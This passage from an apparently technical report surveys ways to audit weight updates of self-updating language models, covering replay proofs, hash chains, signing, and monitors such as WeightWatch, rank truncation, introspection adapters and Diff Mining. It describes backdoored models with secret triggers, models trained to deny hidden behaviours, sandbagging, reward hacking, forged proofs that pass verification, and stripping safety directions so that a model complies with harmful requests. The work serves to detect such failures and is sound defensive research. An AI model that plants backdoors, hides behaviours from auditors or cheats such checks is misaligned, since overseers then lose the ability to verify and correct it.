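These small discrepancies grow over a long run. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) trained a small image classifier for 78,000 steps, then repeated the training with the same starting weights, data order and settings. They divided the distance between the two resulting models by the distance between two independently trained models, so a score of 1 means the replay was no closer to the original than an unrelated model. The score was 0.001 when they replayed one step at a time from saved weights, but 0.955 when they replayed the whole run. Deterministic operations lowered the whole-run score to 0.569, but slowed training and reduced the model's accuracy by more than one percentage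 point.

A self-generated update usually takes far fewer steps than that, so its replay should come much closer. It would still fail an exact comparison if even one weight differed.

Engineers can remove the discrepancies with some loss of speed. *DASH* (2026) reports that making just the attention calculation deterministic can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%. SEAL takes at most 45 seconds to train and score a self-edit. If a whole update slowed down that much, it would take up to about 72 seconds, which seems tolerable. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced the throughput lost to producing identical outputs from about 61.5% to 34% and helped extend the method to reinforcement learning. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software for DeepSeek-V4,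 a frontier model, as deterministic from end to end.

Donaghy and colleagues, of the company Gensyn, went further with OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. They fixed the order of every sum and derived each random number from the seed and that number's position in the sequence. They also published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Someone with an ordinary processor or GPU can replay any step and compare the result bit for bit.

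People ran that training. For updates that a model makes to itself, it seems safest to store the difference in weights whenever it is small enough, and to record what caused the update as an explanation rather than as a backup.

### Proving that the recorded cause produced the weights

A log could contain a harmless self-edit next to weights that came from somewhere else. Jia and colleagues proposed *proof-of-learning* to detect this kind of mismatch, although they had other uses in mind, such as settling who owns a stolen model and checking training that someone else had carried out. The trainer saves the weights every $k$ steps and records the settings and which data each step used, with a signature that prevents anyone from swapping the data later. The starting weights need a proof of their own unless they are random. A verifier then loads the saved weights $W_t$, repeats the next $k$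 steps to get $W'_{t+k}$, and accepts them if

$$d(W_{t+k}, W'_{t+k}) \le \delta,$$

where $d$ is a distance and $\delta$ a tolerance for hardware noise. To save time, the verifier repeats only the largest updates.

The tolerance could let someone leave a small edit out of the log. If the verifier allowed each matrix to differ by 1% of its norm, it would not detect the 27B model's edit, at 0.6% and 0.1%. The verifier also repeats only some updates, so it might never check a small edit.

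Fang, Jia and colleagues, in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), found that the method was easier to cheat than earlier critics had thought. The group included most of the researchers who first proposed the method. They produced false proofs that passed verification, using a fraction of the computation that earlier forgeries needed, and showed that a cheat could influence which updates the verifier checked. They concluded that making the method provably robust would require a better understanding of how training behaves, including its noise. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists robustness to cheating and scaling to large models as unsolved.

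Replaying recent updates could still catch honest mistakes, such as a job that loaded the wrong file. Catching a model or person who deliberately falsifies the log is much harder. Exact replay like OPEN-1B's removes the tolerance, so it detects even small changes, but it only confirms that the recipe produced the weights, and the recipe may still be harmful.

### Checking that the served model is the logged one

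The fingerprints in the log are *cryptographic hashes*. A function such as SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to 32 bytes, and changing a single weight gives a completely different result. Matching hashes therefore show that two files are the same, but differing hashes don't show how many weights changed.

Suppose that update 7 ends with the hash `a41f…` and update 8 begins with `c902…`. Someone has changed the weights in between without logging it. To protect the log as well, software can link its entries in a *hash chain*:

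$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\Vert\, r_i),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $r_i$ is the text of entry $i$, and $\Vert$ means joining the two pieces end to end. If anyone rewrites entry 3, then $c_3$ and every later value change. A person with full control of the log could recompute them all, so somebody else needs to hold a copy of the latest value (who that should be is a question about approval). Jia and colleagues suggest publishing a timestamped signature in a public ledger.

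Signing ties the weights to a publisher. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation. The signing program lists every file in the model with its hash, then signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who published the model and whether the files have changed since it was signed. NVIDIA signs the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue this way.

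A valid signature doesn't show how the publisher made the weights or how the model behaves. In June 2025 the working group behind the standard was still planning to add details such as the sources of the training data. For a model that updates itself, each accepted version would need a new signature. An adapter's signature should also cover the hash of its base model, because the same adapter on another base gives a different model.

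Signatures and file hashes cover the files on disk, but the model runs from a copy in the serving machine's memory, and a faulty transfer can leave part of that copy out of date. Miles can optionally check for this. Before the first transfer, it fills the serving engine's tensors (the arrays that hold the weights) with random values, then sends the weights and compares the engine's copy with the trainer's. The two must match bit for bit unless the operator allows for rounding in a compressed format.

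The random values matter because both sides would normally start from the same checkpoint. If the transfer skipped a matrix, the engine would still have the correct values from that checkpoint, and the comparison would pass until training changed the matrix. With random values, the comparison would fail from the start.

The check runs only once, at the start of training, so it can't detect a transfer that fails on the fiftieth update. RadixArk turns it on automatically only in its own software tests. The mode that sends changed bytes is better at detecting such failures. It records which version each difference applies to, computes a checksum (a short code for detecting errors) for every resulting tensor, and stops before the engine loads anything that doesn't match. But this mode doesn't work with LoRA adapters, which SEAL uses to store its updates.

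Comparing a model's answers is a poor way to tell whether its weights have changed. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that identical weights and prompts can give different outputs on different GPUs, even when the model always picks the most probable token. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the weights changed, and a small edit to the weights could leave most answers the same.

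When several machines serve the model, some may still be running an older version. Before a test starts, Miles checks that each of its separate evaluation machines reports the expected version number, since one outdated machine could mix two versions' results into a single score. In ordinary use, nobody can trace a harmful answer to the update that caused it unless the log records which version gave each answer.

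## What can be read directly from a weight difference?

A weight difference can contain billions of numbers, and an auditor learns almost nothing by reading them one at a time. Researchers instead look for a few directions that account for much of the change. In experiments, auditors have used these directions to find behaviours that people had deliberately trained into a model, even without access to the training data. All the tests below used fine-tuning done by people, so how well the methods work on updates that models make to themselves is partly guesswork.

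### Splitting a difference into directions

*Singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, with the strongest first:

$$\Delta W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots$$

In each piece, $v$ is the input pattern that the piece responds to, $u$ is the direction in which it pushes the output, and $\sigma$, the singular value, is the strength of the push. The vectors $u$ and $v$ are called singular vectors. They all have length one, and the $u$'s are at right angles to each other, as are the $v$'s. For example,

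$$\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0.4\\1.1&1.2\end{pmatrix}=2\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}+0.5\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\-0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the hidden state is $h=(2,1)$. Its dot product with $v_1$ is 2.2, so the first piece adds $2\times2.2=4.4$ along $u_1$. Its dot product with $v_2$ is 0.4, so the second piece adds $0.5\times0.4=0.2$ along $u_2$. Almost all of the update's effect on $h$ is therefore along $u_1$. Over the whole matrix, the first piece accounts for $2^2/(2^2+0.5^2)\approx94\%$ of the squared Frobenius norm.

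The top singular directions of a weight difference may show what an update added because of how training changes a matrix. When an optimiser trains on an input $v$, it adds a multiple of $gv^{\top}$, where $g$ depends on the error in the output. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, point out that any number of steps on the same input therefore gives a rank-one difference. Suppose that 100 examples each contribute a change of size 0.01. If they all teach the same thing and share the same input and output directions, the changes add up to a difference with one singular value of 1. If they teach 100 unrelated things, with directions at right angles to each other, the difference has 100 singular values of 0.01 and no direction stands out.

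Real updates can look like either case. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that most of the top singular vectors of the weight difference matched the subject of the fine-tuning. When the model was trained on pictures of flowers, for example, the vectors corresponded to concepts such as alpine flowers. But *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared two versions of a 32B model, both trained by reinforcement learning on code, and found that the top ten directions in each layer explained only 10 to 19% of the difference between them. This is worrying for self-training methods like Absolute Zero, which also use reinforcement learning on code.

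### Watching for the new directions while the model runs

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, uses the top directions to monitor a model in use:

1. In each layer, subtract the reference model's weights from the updated weights for two matrices, the last one in the attention block and the last one in the feed-forward block. These two write directly into the hidden state.
2. Decompose each difference and keep its top 20 $u$ vectors, which makes 40 directions per layer.
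3. Run the updated model on ordinary conversations. For every token, compute the cosine similarity between the hidden state and each direction, $\cos(h,u)=h\cdot u/\lVert h\rVert$, and record the lowest and highest values.
4. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

Suppose the hidden states in ordinary conversations have similarities to $u=(0.6,0.8)$ between −0.30 and 0.40. A token with hidden state $(4,-2)$ has a similarity of 0.18 and passes. A token with hidden state $(1,3)$ has a similarity of 0.95, so the monitor flags the conversation. The range then widens, and a second conversation of the same kind might pass, so someone has to act on the first alarm.

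With $t$ directions, the false-alarm rate at conversation number $n$ is at most about $2t/n$, because a conversation no different in kind from the earlier ones has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and a $1/n$ chance of setting a new minimum. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, the bound is 4%, and the measured rates were lower.

Each update that a self-updating model accepts can change the top directions. The old ranges may then no longer apply, and someone would have to repeat the calibration by running tens of thousands of conversations through the new weights. This is infeasible for a test-time update that is used for only one answer.

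Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch mainly on models with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. These models were supposed to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained the trigger. The rates below come from the current version of the paper. A request counts as flagged if WeightWatch raised an alarm at any point up to the end of the answer.

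| Training method | Trigger | Triggered requests flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four models | One word or theme, or three words together | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, one model | Any one of three words | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| All weights, 30 checkpoints | One word, or two together | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| All weights, 15 checkpoints | Either of two words | 93.33% | 0.60% |
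| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback, five models | One fixed string | 99.81% | 0.70% |

These results are very good except for the LoRA model's 66.67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this lower rate to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and so widened the normal ranges. When they trained a replacement with rarer words, the rate rose only to 69.70%. The replacement was somewhat incoherent, so the two models aren't fully comparable, but common words probably aren't the whole explanation.

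In the models that responded to either of two words, the monitor missed triggered requests only at checkpoints from step 100 or 200, before the backdoor was fully established at around step 250. For the other models with all weights trained, it flagged every triggered request even at step 100. This could be useful as an early warning. It also suggests that the monitor responds to text the model has trained on, whether or not that text already triggers a harmful behaviour.

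An earlier version of the paper reported much lower detection rates for models with all weights trained: 56% when the trigger required two words together and 73% when either of two words was enough. Those models had learned from a small dataset of uneven quality and often produced incoherent text. Zhong and Raghunathan generated better data and retrained them, and the same monitor flagged 100% and 93%. Detection depended heavily on how cleanly the models had learned the behaviour. A model that writes its own training data can't be relied on to keep it clean, so the older figures may be the better guide for self-updates.

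The method can also detect some of what a model has lost in training. In *unlearning*, developers train a model to forget a topic. WeightWatch flagged 91.00% of questions about Harry Potter in a model that had unlearned the books, and 95.42% of harmful requests in a model whose training had scrambled its response to them. But in a third model, which had unlearned hazardous biology and hacking, it flagged only 36.21% of the relevant questions. False alarm rates ranged from 0.74% to 1.79%.

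None of this works reliably without the reference model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the trained weights themselves instead of the difference, they caught every triggered request in two of the five models trained on poisoned feedback, but only 7% to 45% in the other three, despite allowing about 10% false alarms. Measuring only the distance each prompt's hidden state had moved, and not the direction, also gave inconsistent results, because ordinary safety training moves hidden states too.

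An auditor should also protect the stored differences, because an attacker could use them to undo safety training. Zhong and Raghunathan removed the directions that safety training had added to one model's weights and started the model's answers with a compliant phrase. The model then complied with 82.08% of harmful requests. With the phrase alone, it complied with none.

WeightWatch flags conversations rather than updates, so it can't reveal a backdoor until someone uses it. Anyone deciding whether to accept an update needs a way to look for hidden behaviour beforehand.

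### Keeping only the strongest direction

*SVD rank truncation* is an attempt at this. An auditor replaces every matrix in the difference with its strongest rank-one piece, adds the result to the reference model and questions the altered model. In the two-by-two example, truncation would leave

$$2u_1v_1^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0.96&0.72\\1.28&0.96\end{pmatrix}.$$

The test used models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, built for auditors to practise on. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring too readily to users, and was further trained not to confess to it. All of the training went into LoRA adapters. The hope was that the strongest direction would hold the behaviour and the weaker ones would hold the training to deny it, so that truncation would leave a model that would admit to its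 behaviour.

The researchers asked each truncated model 15 general questions about its quirks. GPT-5 then read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours. The attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right. They ran the experiment nine times and averaged the results.

One model's hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company. With its full adapter, the model gave a bland answer about sometimes hedging too much. With the truncated adapter, it said it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing it under different personas.

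Success depended strongly on the original training material. The method succeeded 85 to 98% of the time on models trained on synthetic documents describing the behaviour, but only 18 to 38% of the time on models trained on transcripts, which show the behaviour in conversation without describing it. Ordinary prompting reached about 40% on the transcript-trained models, so truncation gave no benefit there. Sheshadri and colleagues also found the document-trained models easier to audit with other tools, so the gap isn't specific to SVD.

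One likely reason is that the document models were trained on an account of their own behaviour and can repeat it. Even before they were trained to deny the behaviour, they confessed to it 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the transcript models. Truncation can at best undo the denial, so it can't give a model a description of itself that it never had.

The geometry of the adapters may also matter. A convenient measure is the *stable rank*,

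$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2}{\sigma_1^2}=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}{\sigma_1^2},$$

which is 1 when a single direction accounts for everything and grows as the change spreads out. The two-by-two example has a stable rank of 1.06. In the document adapters, values clustered near the low end, mostly between 1 and 2, while the transcript adapters were less concentrated. That fits the idea that behaviour and denial occupy separate directions in the document models and overlap in the others. However, nobody has checked directly which direction holds what.

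Self-generated updates come in both formats and in some that resemble neither. SEAL's self-edits for factual passages are lists of statements, similar to synthetic documents. Truncation might well bring out the content of such an update, but an auditor can read that content in the logged self-edit. The self-edit doesn't describe the update's unwanted side effects, so truncation is unlikely to make the model report them.

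Absolute Zero and SEAgent learned from their own attempts at tasks, which is closer to learning from transcripts. Their refusals weakened although no training text said they should refuse less. I expect rank truncation to do badly on such a model, probably no better than the 18 to 38% above, because the training text contained no description of the change that the model could report.

Direct edits have no training text. When the 27B model in Fan and colleagues' experiment weakened layer 8 along a direction $u$, it made a rank-one change to each of two matrices. SVD would recover $u$ to within rounding error, but an auditor would need the editing program to learn that $u$ separated finished answers from unfinished ones.

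### Measuring movement towards a known trait

The methods so far use the weight difference to choose which directions to examine. *Contrastive weight arithmetic* instead starts from a trait the auditor already worries about, such as flattery or malice.

An engineer makes two fine-tuned copies of the same model. A system prompt (a standing instruction) asks the model to show the trait while it generates training answers for the first copy, and to show the opposite while it generates answers for the second. The engineer removes the system prompts, trains the copies on the answers and subtracts one set of weights from the other:

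$$w=\theta_+-\theta_-.$$

Then for any later update, with total weight difference $\tau$, the engineer computes

$$\cos(\tau,w)=\frac{\tau\cdot w}{\lVert\tau\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}.$$

A positive value means that the weights have moved towards the trait.

Subtracting the kind copy's weights from the malicious copy's removes the changes that both share. In a simplified example, the weights have only two coordinates, one for writing style and one for malice. The malicious copy has moved by $(3,1)$ and the kind one by $(3,-1)$, since both learned the same style. An innocent update that changes only style, $(4,0)$, has a similarity of 0.95 with the malicious copy's movement, which looks alarming, but a similarity of zero with the difference between the copies, $w=(0,2)$.

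In experiments, comparing weight updates with an "evil" direction helped detect emergent misalignment, the wider misbehaviour that can follow from training on narrow bad data. With a few odd exceptions, similarity to this direction distinguished updates from datasets that cause emergent misalignment from updates from control datasets, and nobody had to find a prompt that made the model misbehave. Adding or subtracting such directions also changed how models behaved, which is some evidence that the directions aren't just a by-product of the data.

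An engineer could build a weight direction for refusing harmful requests and, after every update, compare it with the self-updating model's total weight difference from the reference model. This might have detected the gradual loss of refusals under Absolute Zero. No one appears to have tried it on that model, and the similarity method worked better with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

The cosine can be misleading over a long run. In the toy example, total movements of $(4,1)$ and $(40,1)$ both go one unit towards malice, but the similarity with $w$ falls from 0.24 to 0.025 because the second movement includes much more change in other directions. It would be sensible to record the movement along the trait itself, $\tau\cdot w/\lVert w\rVert$, which is 1 in both cases.

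A larger limitation is that someone has to name the trait and produce examples of it. The method's developers warn that it may detect only misbehaviour that people can already recognise. It could also miss misbehaviour that comes from a model's reasoning about a particular situation rather than from a lasting change in its character. The method produces a single number of uncertain reliability, which is a reason to investigate an update further but hardly enough to accept or reject it.

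### Would an ordinary self-update show up?

Most of the models in these tests had been thoroughly trained to show a single planted behaviour. This favours methods that look at the strongest directions in the weight difference.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) provide an independent check in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and translated WeightWatch-style directions into words. With the best translation method, a word connected to the hidden behaviour appeared among the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. This shows that the directions hold information about the behaviour, and that the finding extends beyond the models Zhong and Raghunathan used.

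They also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For most backdoors, the words that pointed to the backdoor disappeared in the control, as expected. But for a LoRA model that complied with harmful requests, refusal-related words ranked just as high in the control, which was trained only to refuse. The directions showed that the update had affected refusals, but not whether it had weakened them. An auditor examining a self-update would face the same ambiguity.

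In each of these models, the planted behaviour made up between 20 and 50% of the training examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares, and they warn that a backdoor might not appear among the top directions in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune. They used only one model size and trained each model once.

When an update teaches several things, SVD can also blend them. Suppose that one lesson pushes the output along $(1,0)$ and another, equally strong, pushes it along $(0.6,0.8)$, each in response to a different input:

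$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad u_1\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.89\\0.45\end{pmatrix},\qquad u_2\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.45\\-0.89\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top direction lies halfway between the two lessons and matches neither, because SVD always returns perpendicular directions, even when the directions the model learned are not perpendicular.

Zhong and Raghunathan saw signs of such mixtures in commercial models. They looked at ten conversations from the extreme end of one direction's range in Llama 3.1 8B. Two were about Chinese politics, and the other topics included programming help, a Japanese menu and the First World War. Someone who read only the most extreme conversation might have called it a politics direction.

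The amount of training data on a topic didn't predict whether the weight difference would contain a direction for it. In OLMo 7B, a model with public training data, prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only about 0.1% of the sampled examples but had three directions, while politics made up between 1.7 and 3.7% and had none. Zhong and Raghunathan reasonably suggest that some data has little effect on behaviour. But an auditor who finds no direction for a topic can't tell whether the update left the model's behaviour on that topic unchanged or changed it too diffusely to detect.

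Rank truncation had a similar problem on a model that people had trained to exploit 52 biases in its reward system. Keeping one direction per matrix revealed none of the biases, and keeping two revealed three. Keeping three again revealed three, along with the fact that they all concerned rewards. The number of directions kept clearly matters, but an auditor won't know in advance how many things an update has taught the model.

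Some damaging edits have no leading direction. The 4B model in Fan and colleagues' experiment added random noise to its weights. In a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix of pure noise, the strongest direction accounts for only about 0.1% of the squared norm, so the top 20 would reveal very little about the damage. Measuring the size of the change, a different check, might detect it. The 27B model's most successful edit raised a timing parameter, which WeightWatch would not have examined because it checks only two matrices per layer.

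These tests cover only updates that nobody designed to be hard to read. Weights that someone has prepared to mislead an auditor are a harder case.

For self-generated updates, SVD seems most promising when an update teaches one narrow thing, such as a SEAL update on a single passage. Decomposing the total difference from the reference model after every few updates is also worthwhile, because small changes in the same direction add up. The auditor can then test any direction that stands out. If none does, the update still needs the same behavioural tests.

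## Can a tool explain in words what an update changed?

A singular vector is still a list of numbers that somebody has to interpret. Several groups have built tools that describe updates in words instead. These tools can often name the subject of an update and sometimes the behaviour it added. They are worse at showing whether the change is harmful, and researchers have rarely measured how often they flag harmless updates. People made all the updates used to test these tools.

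### Planting a change and asking about it

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem WeightDiffQA. A tool receives a model, an updated version of it and a question about how the two differ, and must answer in natural language. For a self-updating model, the question might be "Which requests do you now answer that you used to refuse?"

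A tool's description of a real update is hard to check because nobody knows everything the update changed. Researchers therefore plant a change, ask the tool to describe it, and compare the answer with what they planted. A good score applies only to the kinds of change that researchers thought to plant.

### Training a model to describe its own update

Goel and colleagues' method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), trains an adapter that makes an updated model describe its own update:

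1. Choose a topic, such as the NBA, and have a chatbot answer 270 questions in the style of a fan.
2. Fine-tune a copy of $M$ on those answers with a rank-one LoRA adapter. The copy should bring up the NBA only when a message starts with a secret trigger, such as "Your SEP code is 432", and should otherwise answer as $M$ would.
3. Repeat this for 4,660 topics.
4. Train one more adapter, $A$. Software adds $A$ to each of the fine-tuned copies, asks "What topic were you trained on?" and adjusts only $A$ to make the right answer more likely.
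5. To examine a new update, add $A$ to the updated model and ask the same question.

Step 4 minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log P_{M_i\oplus A}(y_i\mid q),$$

where $M_i\oplus A$ is the $i$-th fine-tuned copy with $A$ added, and $y_i$ is its topic. If the NBA copy gives the right answer a probability of 0.05, it adds 3.0 to the sum. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.1. The adapter and the question are the same for every copy, so if two copies give different answers, the difference must come from their updates.

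Goel and colleagues tested DIT on 100 new topics. In a second experiment, each update trained the model on 100 invented news stories about one event. A separate adapter had to produce the headline, which did not appear in the stories. Another model scored every answer from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). The table gives average scores for two models with 4 billion weights each.

| Method | Topic, Qwen3 | Topic, Gemma3 | Headline, Qwen3 | Headline, Gemma3 |
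|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the updated model directly | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Guess from its answers to 20 questions | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| The same, with the secret trigger | 4.73 | 4.62 | – | – |
| Have it write a story and summarise that | – | – | 3.65 | 4.11 |
| DIT | 4.76 | 4.82 | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| DIT adapter from the other experiment | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.08 |

On hidden topics, DIT did about as well as an auditor who already knew the trigger. Without the trigger, an automated investigator did badly even though it could send up to 100 queries to both versions of the Qwen model. DIT's lead was smaller on headlines, because a model that has learned only one story will produce it when prompted for a story.

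The last row is discouraging because an adapter that had learned to name topics was almost useless for headlines, and vice versa. Goel and colleagues blame the small and uniform training sets. An operator rarely knows beforehand what kind of change an update made, so they would struggle to choose the right adapter.

DIT transferred better between forms of update. The topic adapter was trained only on rank-one differences, but it scored 4.79 on rank-64 differences for Qwen and 4.88 for Gemma. On differences from full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, it scored 4.58 for Gemma but only 2.75 for Qwen, where 31% of the answers got a 5 and 43% got a 1.

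DIT could not find the triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit code, the adapters got 0 of 100 right on each of five models. Goel and colleagues compare this to reading a program that stores only a hash of its password. You can see what the program does when it accepts the password, but you can't work out the password from the hash.

Goel and colleagues report scores only for updates that had a topic or headline to find, so they give no false-alarm rate. Every training example also had an answer, so the adapter never learned to reply that nothing notable had changed. It would probably name a topic even after a harmless update.

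### Training on more kinds of change

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept this design but used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and far more varied training. They made 682 fine-tunes in eight categories, including backdoors, harmful personas, odd habits and *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on some questions). They trained the main adapter on six of the categories, then added a second stage of training that rewarded accurate reports over invented ones.

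The adapter worked on models unlike those it had trained on. On AuditBench, an automated investigator with ten guesses per model identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time using the adapter, compared with 53% using the next-best tool. The lead is modest, but the adapter got many of the models to report behaviour that they had learned to deny.

Another test is more relevant to the concern about self-written training data. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. Someone reading the training data would have seen only harmless text and encrypted text. The adapter and a program that summarised its reports were allowed five guesses per run. They identified the loss of refusals in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models, but the reports never mentioned the cipher.

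Shenoy and colleagues say that false positives are common. The adapter tends to make a model report one of the behaviours from the adapter's training even when the model has none of them. The problem is especially bad on the original, unmodified model. They had no harmless fine-tunes of the 70B model to use as controls, so they give no false-positive rate for harmless updates.

The nearest figure comes from the sandbagging test. Two models that really were sandbagging claimed to do so in 33.0% of their answers. AuditBench models with other hidden behaviours made the same claim in 15.8%. Suppose that one update in 20 causes sandbagging. The probability after a single such claim is then

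$$\frac{0.05\times0.330}{0.05\times0.330+0.95\times0.158}\approx0.10,$$

so the claim only doubles the auditor's suspicion, from 5% to 10%.

Adding harmless examples to the training might reduce false claims, but it also seems to reduce correct ones. In experiments without the second training stage, adding 100 models with harmless personas reduced correct reports of misaligned behaviour on AuditBench from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that the adapter had become biased towards harmless answers.

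The choice of reference model also affects how often the adapter's reports are correct. For two behaviours, the reports were correct 22% and 26% of the time when the behaviour arrived in a later update, but 8% and 10% of the time when it was already in the model the adapter was trained on. If an operator approves a bad update by mistake and then trains a new adapter on the resulting model, that adapter will be less likely to reveal what the update changed. Keeping the old reference model and its adapter would be safer.

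### Comparing next-token scores

The simplest alternative is to give both versions the same prompts and ask a language model to describe how their answers differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that this worked well for obvious changes. In one case, the method detected that a fine-tuned model's answers had become much shorter, and a count confirmed that they averaged 68 tokens instead of 496. But it missed another model's planted behaviour, which was to assume that the user was a woman. Comparing answers can only reveal changes that show up in the sample.

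Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look at what the model nearly wrote. Before producing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Diff Mining runs both versions on the same ordinary web text and computes, for each token $v$ and each context $x$,

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{updated}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{reference}}(x),$$

where $\ell^v(x)$ is the score of $v$ as the next token. Here is an invented example with three possible next tokens after "The weather today is":

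| Next token | Reference score | Updated score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| cold | 4.8 | 4.7 | −0.1 |
| cake | −2.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

The probability of "cake" rises from 0.05% to 0.23%, so an auditor who reads a few answers will almost certainly never see the word. But its score has risen more than any other. If its score also rises the most in thousands of unrelated contexts, the update probably had something to do with cake.

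For each context, Diff Mining lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear on these lists. A typical run uses the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 contexts.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on the 70B model that people had trained to exploit 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One pass, with no hints about what to look for, found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. One bias was to add chocolate to recipes, and "chocolate" was on the list in 12.5% of contexts. "AI" appeared in about 60%, which fits the biases' common theme. Introspection adapters got the same model to describe 16 of the biases, but never its overall aim of pleasing reward models.

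The two results aren't directly comparable, because an admission describes a behaviour and a token only indicates a subject. An auditor who sees "chocolate" still has to discover that the model puts it in recipes where it doesn't belong. Kocher and colleagues already had the list of biases when they matched tokens to them, and some matches are loose, such as "math" for a habit of reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult. The top tokens also included "for", "in" and "to". The results also depend on the choice of text. Colour words, which pointed to a bias about colours in Spanish answers, appeared with multilingual text.

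If an update taught a model several things, non-negative matrix factorisation can sort the tokens into groups. It takes a table with one row per context and one column per token, and approximates it as a sum of a few patterns of tokens that tend to rise together. For a model that had learned false facts about cake baking and Python comments, it produced one group about baking and another about code, although "Cake" also appeared in the code group. A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, from headings in the training documents.

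Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on models that had learned something distinctive, and they don't report a false-alarm rate. The method always returns a ranked list, even after a harmless update, and some of their examples suggest what that list might contain. For a model that had learned to reason step by step, the list included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay", which is reassuring. But when the researchers mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data, pornographic words often rose in the ranking, which an auditor could easily mistake for a sign of a harmful update.

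### Comparing hidden states on ordinary text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare hidden states instead of scores. They run both versions on 10,000 ordinary texts and, at a middle layer, subtract one hidden state from the other for each of the first five tokens. They then average over the texts:

$$\bar\delta_j=\text{average of }\big(h_j^{\text{updated}}-h_j^{\text{reference}}\big).$$

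Suppose the differences on three texts are $(0.5, 0.3)$, $(0.4,-0.2)$ and $(0.6,-0.1)$. Their average is $(0.5, 0)$. The second entry cancels out because its sign varies with the text. The first entry remains because the update adds roughly the same shift whatever the model is reading.

There are two ways to turn this average into words. One is to find the tokens it points towards. The other is to add a large multiple of it to the hidden states while the updated model writes, which exaggerates its effect. When this was done to a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the model responded to a request for a joke with text about tripling your risk and buying high-growth stocks.

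Minder and colleagues tested 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. An automated investigator with these clues was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training data that contained only sequences of numbers. Reading that data would not have revealed the preference, but "cat" and "kitty" were among the top tokens.

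These traces depend on narrow training. Minder and colleagues suspect that they are a form of overfitting, and found that mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed them. In a direct comparison on one small model, Diff Mining was less affected than their method, even with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. A SEAL update on a single passage is about as narrow as training gets, so either method might identify the passage's subject. Many rounds of varied coding tasks, as in Absolute Zero, would probably leave a fainter trace.

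The comparison reveals harmless subjects, such as baking, as well as risky investments, so a trace alone isn't a reason to reject an update. Minder and colleagues' main results measure how well the investigator identifies real fine-tuning aims, not how often it would call a harmless update suspicious.

### Asking a frontier model to read the weights

The MIT group behind weight-space programming tested whether GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, could read other models' weights without special training. According to Ahmed, Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. It succeeded once it could inspect the models' attention patterns, which show how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. But those patterns come from running the models on text, so Astra was no longer relying on the weights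 alone.

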